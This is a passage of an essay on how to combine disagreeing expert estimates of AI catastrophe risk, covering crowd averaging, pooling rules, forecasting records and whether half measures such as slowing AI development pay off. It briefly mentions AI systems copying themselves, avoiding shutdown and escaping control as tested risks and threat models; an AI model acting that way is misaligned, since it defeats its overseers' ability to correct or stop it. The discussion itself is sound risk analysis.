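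The opposite error is the false dilemma, which ignores options that do exist. A bar owner commits it if she says that a noise law would close her bar, when the law could just require her to turn the music down after midnight. "Either we stop AI or we race" is also a false dilemma. Logicians would call the two policies contraries, meaning that they can't both be right but can both be wrong, so an argument against one is not enough to justify the other. Häggström may be wrong to argue that slowing down wouldn't help much, but he doesn't make this mistake, because he considers that option.

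### When the average is a good estimate

If a question has a number as its answer, and people err in opposite directions, their average deserves some trust. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll named this condition in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). Two estimates bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. Here are three pairs of estimates of a quantity whose true value is 10:

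| Estimates | Their errors | Average of their errors | Average estimate | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 12 | 4 and 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 and 8 | 6 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 and 20 | 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 |

If the true value is 10, estimates of 6 and 12 bracket it, so their errors partly cancel and the average is closer than either. Estimates of 4 and 8 are both too low, so their errors don't cancel. Their average is off by 4, which is also the expected error from picking one of them by coin toss. Estimates of 9 and 20 bracket the truth, and averaging them beats the coin toss, but the first estimate alone is much closer. When two estimates bracket the truth, their average beats both only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

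Larrick and Soll found in experiments that people often miss the benefit of bracketing. Many expected the average of two people's estimates to be no closer to the truth than a typical single estimate. They made this mistake less often when bracketing was common or easy to see. So although people seem to favor the middle too much when choosing cameras, they seem to undervalue it when combining estimates, where there is often good reason to use it.

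An exact formula connects the error of an average to the disagreement behind it:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. For 4 and 8, the squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. Each estimate is 2 away from their mean of 6, so the variance is 4. The formula gives 20 − 4 = 16, and the average is indeed off by 4. (The proof is short. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Here the numbers are the errors.)

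A variance is never negative, so the average never does worse than the typical judge by this measure. It does better even with 4 and 8, which don't bracket the truth, because squaring makes one error of 6 count for more than two errors of 4.

The formula, known as the diversity prediction theorem, doesn't imply that more disagreement makes for a better average, though some people read it that way. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* explains that the formula holds however disagreement and individual error are related, so greater disagreement may come with greater error. If the person who said 4 had said 0, the variance would have risen from 4 to 16, but the average squared error would have risen from 20 to 52. The average would have moved from 6 to 4, further from the truth. Likewise, if one camp in the AI debate adopts a more extreme estimate, the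 camps disagree more, but their average may well get worse.

### How often errors cancel

Two people's guesses bracket the truth half the time if each person is as likely to guess too high as too low and their errors are independent. Measured rates can be much lower. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports two experiments in which people estimated the same quantity twice. Their answers bracketed the truth 21% of the time in one experiment and 18% in the other. When people gave the second answer from the perspective of somebody who disagreed with them, the rates rose to 36% and 42%.

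Two different people's guesses would probably bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low, more often than two guesses from one person. In the first of these experiments, taking the perspective of someone who disagreed made people's two guesses bracket the truth more often, but averaging them brought no overall benefit. Presumably the guesses made from that perspective were often on the other side of the truth but further from it than people's own. Someone who forms a moderate view of AI by imagining what the other camp would say faces the same problem.

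Even when different people really disagree, averaging their views can also mislead if they share information. Suppose everyone in a crowd has read a report that puts some quantity at 4, when the truth is 10. Each person has also taken a private measurement, and these measurements scatter evenly around 10. If everyone weights the report and their own measurement equally, their answers average 7. A million people would still average 7, because averaging cancels the errors in the measurements but not the error in the report.

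*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) builds on Palley and Soll's 2019 correction for this, in which people give their own estimate and also predict what others will say. In the example, each person knows that the others have read the report but can only guess at their measurements, and the best guess is the person's own estimate. The predictions therefore average 5.5, which is closer to the report than the average estimate of 7. That gap of 1.5 shows that the shared report is pulling the average down, so the simplest version of the method moves the average up by the same amount, to 8.5. Surveys of AI experts could easily add a question asking for this prediction.

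Sharing a way of thinking also makes errors line up. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked 152 people to date 40 historical events. They told some to think carefully, with no time limit, and others to follow their intuition and answer within seven seconds. They then averaged the answers of groups of various sizes. The averages were off by this many years:

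| People in the group | All careful | All intuitive | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 203 | 197 |
| 2 | 150 | 159 | 141 |
| 20 | 92 | 88 | 63 |
| 48 | 88 | 82 | 52 |

Going from 20 careful thinkers to 48 reduced the error by only about four years. Replacing half of the 48 with intuitive thinkers reduced it by 35 years, although intuitive thinkers were no better individually. The errors of two careful thinkers had an average correlation of 0.18, while those of a careful and an intuitive thinker were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

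But different kinds of people don't necessarily make different errors. According to *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, mixing social groups helps a small crowd only if people's group has at least a moderate effect on their estimates and the groups' averages fall on opposite sides of the truth. Its seven surveys suggest that real questions rarely meet these conditions. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions and found that the crowd beat its average member overall but did far better on some questions than on others. Social influence sometimes led people to herd, which made the crowd worse.

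Opposed interests are a more promising sign of bracketing. If the seller of a house exaggerates its value and the buyer talks it down, the truth probably lies between their figures. In the AI debate, interests don't always conflict this way. A company that sells AI and a campaigner who wants to ban it can both gain from saying that AI will soon be extremely powerful, so any exaggeration would be in the same direction.

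### The record on AI progress

People who forecast AI progress draw on much the same papers, test results and trends, so we might expect them to err in the same direction, and mostly they did. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

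| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
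| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two test scores were already bolder than most. Averaging his 32% with a more cautious forecast of, say, 20% would have given 26%, so the midpoint would have been further from the actual 94% than his forecast alone.

Todd had also split the difference in his own forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last or progress would return to the older, slower trend. He often forecast a figure halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Like the estimate of a four-metre flood, his halfway figure limited how wrong he could be, but he had no particular reason to expect progress at that speed.

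He made another mistake that others may well have shared. On tests like these, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had thought of it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Anyone who made that mistake would tend to forecast too low, and averaging several such forecasts wouldn't correct the error.

The result depends on whom one counts as bold. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* described AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%. If 75% is right, someone who expected half the scenario's pace was as far below the actual pace as the scenario was above it, and the average of the two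 was exactly right. But even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Averaging that forecast with any lower one would have made it worse.

The cautious forecasters' record may not be enough reason to ignore them from now on. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes research by Soll, Larrick and Mannes that supports doing something similar. They found that when judges' past performance is known, it is best to average only the top ones, but they used a survey of professional economists that goes back to 1968. The record on AI is much shorter, and it contains fewer separate tests than the table has rows, because the same fast trend decided most of them. Somebody who expected fast progress for a bad reason would have done well on nearly every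 row. Forecasters also learn. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. The cautious forecasters were also right about something important, that there would be no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Most people, including Todd, expected the same.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

It doesn't follow that people also underestimate the probability of a catastrophe. Forecasters of AI progress can check their results every few months, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. One that destroyed civilization would leave nobody to check the forecasts. The lack of a catastrophe so far also does little to show which camp is right, since both worry mainly about systems more capable than today's.

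Skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds. Similarly, people who were right about test scores and revenue may not do as well on other questions.

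The record on progress matters for some estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is low because researchers have until the 2040s to make AI safe should raise their estimate, unless they can find another reason to think it is low, but someone whose estimate is low because they expect AI to be easy to control has no such reason to change it.

Two probability estimates can't bracket the outcome of a single event that either happens or doesn't. Suppose again that one group of experts puts the probability of catastrophe at 11% and another at 90%. If it happens, both figures were too low, and if it doesn't, both were too high. They might bracket the probability that an ideally reasonable person would assign on today's evidence, but nobody can look that up. Keck and Tang had a similar problem when they asked people to forecast matches in the 2018 football World Cup. They used bookmakers'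 odds as a stand-in for the true probabilities, and could also check the forecasts against the results of 48 matches. For AI catastrophe, we have neither trustworthy odds nor a comparable set of results.

The average of two different forecasts still always has a lower squared error than the two forecasts have on average. The simple average of 11% and 90% is 50.5%, though other rules for combining probabilities give other figures. If the catastrophe happens, the squared error of 50.5% is 0.245, while the two experts' squared errors average 0.401. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.255 and 0.411. Someone who has no idea which expert to believe can therefore expect a lower squared error from using the average than from picking an expert at random. But that would be equally true if both experts had chosen their numbers at random, so it is no evidence that the risk is near 50%.

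The midpoint is evidence about the risk only if there is some reason to think the two camps err in opposite directions. Plausibly, the experts at 90% overlook ways things could go well, and the experts at 11% overlook ways they could go badly. But the camps also rely on many of the same arguments and experiments, and a flaw in one of those could make both estimates too high or both too low.

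## Combine the probabilities before choosing a policy

Someone choosing an AI policy needs a probability of catastrophe, and has to get it from people who disagree. Philosophers have debated how far a person should move towards someone who disagrees with them, and statisticians have debated pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The choice of rule can make a large difference. For estimates of 20% and 0.1%, one common rule gives about 10% and another about 1.6%.

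### How far to move towards someone who disagrees

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Tonight neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks both friends should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

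Philosophers call this the equal weight view. Elga (2006) defends it in *Reflection and Disagreement* with the example of a horse race. Two equally good judges watch the finish and confidently disagree about whether horse A or horse B won. If the first judge could reasonably be 70% sure that she was right, she would have some evidence that she is the better judge. After many such disagreements, she would be extremely confident of it without ever checking a result. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that she should be only 50% sure that she was right.

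The argument applies only to peers. Elga defines a peer as someone I would expect to be right as often as I am when we disagree, setting aside my own reasoning about the question. Such people are rarer than they seem. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. She therefore has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion half the time, and needn't move halfway toward Beth's view.

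Disagreements about AI are linked in the same way. A researcher who expects catastrophe usually also disagrees with the sceptics about how fast AI will improve, what goals it will acquire and how far to trust abstract arguments. By Elga's reasoning, neither side has to adopt a view halfway between the two. People could use this as an excuse never to listen to the other side, but Elga thinks his view still requires much more deference than most people show.

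Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects giving opinions equal weight, even between peers. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a hypothesis, but one arrives at 80% and the other at 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, which gives the evidence itself no weight once they have formed opinions about it. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they meet and settle on the average, 80%, the equal weight view implies that they are now reasonable, though neither was before. Kelly thinks other people's opinions should count alongside the original evidence rather than replace it.

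According to *More hope for conciliationism*, views like Elga's have had a largely negative reception. Weatherson (2013) also points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that the equal weight view awkwardly implies that anyone who accepts it should become less confident of it, because many able philosophers reject it.

Kelly makes an exception for a third party who can't see the evidence and knows only that two equally well-informed people say 80% and 20%. He thinks 50% is at least as reasonable as any other figure for that person. A legislator who knows little about AI is in nearly this position and can pool the experts' estimates without waiting for the philosophers to agree. A legislator who has studied the arguments should also use their own judgment of them.

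### When agreement should raise confidence

Averaging gives odd results when people nearly agree. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) discuss an example from Christensen in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and asks an equally good colleague, who works it out independently and is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague has just confirmed the dose.

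Easwaran and colleagues say that two people's opinions can together justify more confidence than either person had, which they call synergy. They propose a rule that multiplies odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If two people each think it 80% likely that horse A won, the rule multiplies 4 by 4 to give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. For the two doctors, it gives about 99.9%.

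*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that this rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It suits people who are equally reliable and have independent evidence. It also treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which can matter a great deal. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who arrive at 25% from independent evidence. If they both started at 50%, each found evidence against the event, and their combined evidence justifies 10%. If they both started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and their combined evidence justifies 50%.

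Suppose two AI experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If both started at 50% and each found independent evidence of safety, the combined probability is about 6%. If both started at 1% and each found independent evidence of danger, it is about 86%. Neither figure is usable, because AI experts share much of their evidence and nobody knows what probabilities they started from. But the example shows that the best estimate can lie outside the range of the experts' estimates.

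### Two ways to average

The two main pooling rules stay within the range. The arithmetic mean of probabilities adds them up and divides by the number of people:

(20% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 10.05%

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the square root (for two people) or the *n*th root (for *n* people). A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001:

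√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%

"Splitting the difference" between two experts' estimates could mean averaging the probabilities or taking the geometric mean of the odds, since both rules treat the experts equally. For estimates of 11% and 90%, the rules give similar results, 50.5% and 51.3%. They can differ much more when an estimate is very close to 0 or 100%. Suppose a government has worked out that a pause would do more good than harm if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. If one expert's estimate is very close to 0, the average of the probabilities can be above 5% while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability below it, so the government should pause under the first rule but not under the second.

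Each rule has a property that the other lacks. The arithmetic mean keeps probabilities adding up correctly. *Average probabilities, not log odds* includes an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. The figures can be rescaled to add up to 100%, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

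The geometric mean copes better with new evidence. Suppose both experts learn of an experiment and agree that its result is five times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by five, so the one at 20% moves to 56% and the one at 0.1% moves to 0.5%. It shouldn't matter whether they pool their views before or after hearing the news:

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
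|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 36% | 28% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The mismatch in the first row disappears if we also update the experts' weights. The expert at 20% thought the experimental result more likely than the other expert did, and so deserves more weight once it comes in. When we don't know which of the two is right, probability theory implies raising that expert's weight from 50% to 64%. Updating first then also gives 36%.

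Easwaran and colleagues make a similar complaint about arithmetic averaging, using two coins. One person thinks each coin has a one-third chance of landing heads, and another thinks the chance is two-thirds. Both agree that the tosses don't affect each other. After their probabilities are averaged, however, a head on the first coin raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. But this increase makes sense for somebody who doesn't know which person is right, because a head is some evidence for the person who expected more of them.

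The rules also react differently to extreme estimates. If the expert at 0.1% switches to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 10%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.6% to 0.16%. An expert who has good grounds for calling something nearly impossible therefore has little effect on the arithmetic mean. Their estimate counts fully in the geometric mean, but one overconfident person can also pull that result as close to zero as they like.

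On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean has the better record. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that it beat the arithmetic mean on 69 geopolitical questions, and commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report the same for yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. One commenter's simulation suggests a reason. If several people each glance at the same football match at a different moment and estimate the home team's chances, the most extreme estimates usually come from those who looked late and know the most, because estimates tend to become more extreme as the match goes on. The geometric mean does well there because it gives extreme estimates more influence.

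The essay itself describes the opposite situation, in which one expert is roughly right, the others add nothing, and we can't tell who is right. The correct probability is then the arithmetic mean of their estimates, each weighted by the chance that its author is the one who is right. So the choice of rule depends on why the experts disagree.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute studied this for AI in the spring of 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarize in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so they don't represent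 AI experts in general.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert 31. They estimated, among other things, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100:

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
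|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Many participants said that even their small changes of mind weren't due to the arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also didn't disagree much about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned experts started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

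The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organization would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory, so the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 should have raised their estimates somewhat. But the researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap.

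The two groups had seen the same arguments, so they look more like two rival models of the world, at most one of which is roughly right, than like two spectators, one of whom watched more of the match. That favours the arithmetic mean, which gives about 10% if both groups are equally likely to be right. Someone who gives the concerned experts only a one in four chance of being right gets about 5%, and someone who gives them one in twenty gets about 1%. A person can therefore side mostly with the sceptics and still end up with a figure many times higher than theirs.

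An equally weighted average lets anyone raise the result by naming a high number. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about 1%, which makes buying a ticket seem well worthwhile. We can give the tenth person almost no weight because we know how lotteries work. Nobody understands advanced AI that well, so it is much harder to justify giving either group no weight.

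### Estimates in 2026

The forecasts in that study are more than three years old, and so is the best-known survey of AI researchers, which dates from 2023. The survey included three differently worded questions about extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario,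 in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The combined estimate is again an arithmetic mean, with each column weighted by the probability of its scenario. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and ignores anything in between, gets 6% by 2100. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress so far, so putting nearly all the weight on the slow scenario would be hard to defend.

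People who work on these risks give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, gives a figure of 10–20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He also says anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

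Superforecasters are no longer reliably the calmer group. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between their predictions and those of experts in the panel's first surveys. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. (An event of that size is far from a global catastrophe, so these answers don't show that superforecasters have come round on extinction.)

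Pooling all these figures would be a mistake because they are about different events. If AI took control and kept everyone alive, that would count as a disaster in the summit survey but not in LEAP's. Averaging 25% and 10% would give 17.5%, which is not an estimate of the probability of any one event.

Experts may also assume different policies when they give their estimates. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill 10% of humanity. If a person's estimate is low because they expect governments to act, it is no argument against acting. A decision maker needs each expert's probability of catastrophe under racing, pacing and a pause, and should pool the estimates for each policy separately.

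LEAP's scenarios come closest to this. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress increases the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, which supports pacing. Still, the fivefold difference by 2100 doesn't measure what pacing would achieve. Progress could be slow because AI turns out to be hard to improve, and a law that slows it by a few months wouldn't turn the rapid scenario into the slow one.

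If all such numbers are close to guesswork, a government shouldn't care whether its pooled figure is 9% or 10%. It should check whether the same policy is best at 1%, 5% and 20%. The choice of pooling rule matters only if the best policy changes between those figures, in which case the government should say which rule it used and why.

### Don't average the actions

Once the probabilities are pooled, the averaging should stop, because a halfway action can be the worst choice, as the four-metre flood wall was. The best choice may even be one that neither side recommends, as a variation on another example from Christensen shows. Two doctors examine a very sick patient whose symptoms fit two theories. One doctor gives theory A 65% and theory B 35%, and the other gives A 35% and B 65%. They can average their probabilities to get 50% for each theory, but they can't average the treatments, because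 the two theories call for incompatible ones.

To see what they should do, suppose that each theory's treatment saves 90% of patients if the theory is right and 10% if it is wrong. Giving half of each treatment saves 20% either way. There is also an older drug that saves 60% whichever theory is right. The patient's chances of survival are then:

| Treatment | By the first doctor's probabilities | By the second doctor's | By the pooled probabilities |
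|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for A | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Treatment for B | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| Half of each | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Older drug | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first doctor would choose the treatment for A and the second the treatment for B. If they pool their probabilities, the best choice is the older drug, which neither would have chosen alone. Splitting the difference between their treatments would instead give them the option in the table that both consider worst.

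People make the mistake the doctors could make when they reason that one side wants a ten-year AI pause and the other wants none, so five years must be about right. Under the government's 5% cut-off, the expert at 20% favours a pause and the expert at 0.1% opposes one. A pooled figure of 10% is above the cut-off and would justify the first expert's full pause, while 1.6% is below it and would justify none. Neither figure is a reason to halve the pause, though a slower pace could still be the best policy, as the older drug is for the patient.

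## Work out whether half the measure gives half the benefit

A government that has pooled its experts' probabilities still needs to know how much safety each policy would bring if AI is dangerous, and how much would be lost if it isn't. If half the restraint brings half the safety for half the loss, as people who favor the middle often assume, the middle is never better than both full restraint and none. With half the loss, the middle is best only if it brings more than half the safety, and it can be the worst choice if it brings much less.

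Suppose alignment will turn out to be either easy or hard. If it is easy, racing is worth 100, because the benefits arrive soonest and nothing goes badly wrong. If it is hard, racing ends in catastrophe and is worth 0. Stopping is worth 60 either way, since people go without much of what AI could have done for them but stay alive. A half measure is worth 80 if alignment is easy, because it costs half as much as stopping. If alignment is hard, it is worth *h*, which depends on how much safety half the restraint brings. (The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.)

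| Policy | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Half measure that brings partial safety (*h* = 50) | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Half measure that brings no safety (*h* = 0) | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Stopping | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Two people could agree on the odds, the value of racing and the value of stopping, yet one could rank the half measure first and the other last, only because they disagree about *h*.

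### When the middle wins

The odds needn't be even. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard. With *h* = 50, the expected values are:

Racing: 100 × (1 − *p*) = 100 − 100*p*

Half measure: 80 × (1 − *p*) + 50*p* = 80 − 30*p*

Stopping: 60

The half measure beats racing when 80 − 30*p* is more than 100 − 100*p*, which happens when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. It beats stopping when 80 − 30*p* is more than 60, which happens when *p* is below 2/3, or about 67%. So someone who thinks alignment is probably easy and someone who thinks it is probably hard could both be right to choose it.

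With *h* = 0, the half measure is worth 80 × (1 − *p*), which is four-fifths of what racing is worth, so it never beats racing. (If alignment is certain to be hard, both are worth nothing.) The half measure beats stopping when *p* is below 25%, but racing is then better than either.

The same algebra works for any *h*. The half measure is best when *p* lies between 20/(20 + *h*) and 20/(80 − *h*), provided the first number is smaller than the second:

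| *h* | The half measure is best when the probability that alignment is hard is |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 30 | never (all three policies tie at 40%) |
| 40 | 33–50% |
| 50 | 29–67% |
| 55 | 27–80% |

At *h* = 30, half the restraint brings exactly half of the 60 that stopping would bring. The half measure is then always worth the average of racing and stopping, so it can't be worth more than the better of the two. Half the safety for half the sacrifice is therefore a reason to pick whichever extreme is better. To be worth choosing, a half measure has to provide more than half the safety or require less than half the sacrifice. For example, if it were worth 90 when alignment is easy, then even with *h* = 30 it would be worth 66 at a *p* of 40%, where racing and stopping are each worth 60.

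### Gradual benefits and thresholds

A payoff curve is concave if each further bit of restraint adds less benefit than the one before, and convex if it adds more. Half the restraint therefore gives more than half the benefit on a concave curve, and less than half on a convex one. Sleep has a concave payoff, since the first four hours of a night do more good than the next four. Heating milk to kill bacteria has a threshold, and milk heated only halfway to the necessary temperature is warm enough for the bacteria to multiply.

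The bacteria example shows that *h* could even be lower than the value of racing. This might happen if a slowdown reassured everybody without making AI safer, and they relaxed other precautions as a result.

A more detailed version of the example has five degrees of restraint. In the gradual case, each step adds less safety than the one before. In the threshold case, a measure adds no safety until it reaches 60% of a full stop, when it provides the same safety as a full stop. Alignment is again equally likely to be easy or hard.

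| Restraint | If easy | If hard, gradual | If hard, threshold | Expected value, gradual | Expected value, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A quarter | 90 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| Half | 80 | 50 | 0 | 65 | 40 |
| Three-quarters | 70 | 58 | 60 | 64 | 65 |
| A full stop | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the threshold case, the three-quarters measure is the best of the five and the half measure is the worst. The failure of a half measure therefore doesn't imply that only a full stop will work, though people who argue against half measures sometimes conclude this. If a threshold exists, the policy to aim for is the least burdensome one that is safely past it.

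The half measure isn't always best in the gradual case either. If the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 60%, the three-quarters measure overtakes the half measure, by 62.8 to 62. With a concave curve, the right amount of restraint changes a little whenever the probability does, while with a threshold it stays the same over a range of probabilities and then jumps.

### Two likely answers with nothing between them

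Nobody knows where a threshold for AI would be, and the shape of that uncertainty matters too. Suppose we believe alignment researchers will need either no extra time or ten extra years, with even odds. Statisticians call this belief bimodal because it has two peaks. How long should the delay be?

The answer depends on the loss function, a rule that sets how bad each error is. Under squared error, being ten years off is four times as bad as being five years off. Under absolute error, it is twice as bad. Under an all-or-nothing rule, all errors are equally bad.

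| Rule | No delay | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Average absolute error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success if only the exact delay will do | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Five years is the best delay under squared error. Under absolute error, every delay from zero to ten years is equally good. If only the right delay will work, five years is certain to fail. This could happen if AI escaped control after too short a delay and the public abandoned the whole policy during too long a delay. Squared error is a sensible rule for judging forecasts, and it made averages look good when the question was what to believe, but that is no particular reason to use it to decide how long to wait.

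New evidence also changes the best choice differently under the three rules. If the chance that researchers need ten years rises to 60%, the best choice under squared error is six years instead of five, while under the other two rules it is ten.

Delaying AI development too briefly may be fatal, which is a worse error than wasting time by delaying too long. If researchers need either no extra time or more than five years to make AI safe, a five-year delay would succeed only where no delay was needed. It would sacrifice a great deal and add no safety in either case.

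A middling delay looks much better if the likely answers are closer together. Suppose that, if alignment is hard, researchers are equally likely to need one, two, three, four or ten years, and that any shorter delay than they need is useless. A five-year delay is then enough in four cases out of five, so it brings 80% of the benefit of a ten-year one, and *h* is 48. The payoff has a threshold in each case, but the expected payoff rises gradually because nobody knows which case is real. If researchers are equally likely to need six, seven, eight, nine or ten years, a five-year delay is never enough, and *h* is 0.

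So a critic of pacing has to show both that partly solved alignment is worthless and that the extra time from pacing is unlikely to be enough to finish solving it.

### How hard alignment might be

The best-known picture of these beliefs is a graph that Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew in June 2023. It shows how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe, on a scale that runs from "trivial" through "steam engine" and "Apollo" to "P vs. NP" (a famous unsolved problem in theoretical computer science) and "impossible". Curves show different people's views, and Anthropic's is spread over most of the scale with a bump between the steam engine and Apollo.

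Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks alignment would be no harder than building the steam engine if researchers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can detect. But he thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence has come in against this. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP.

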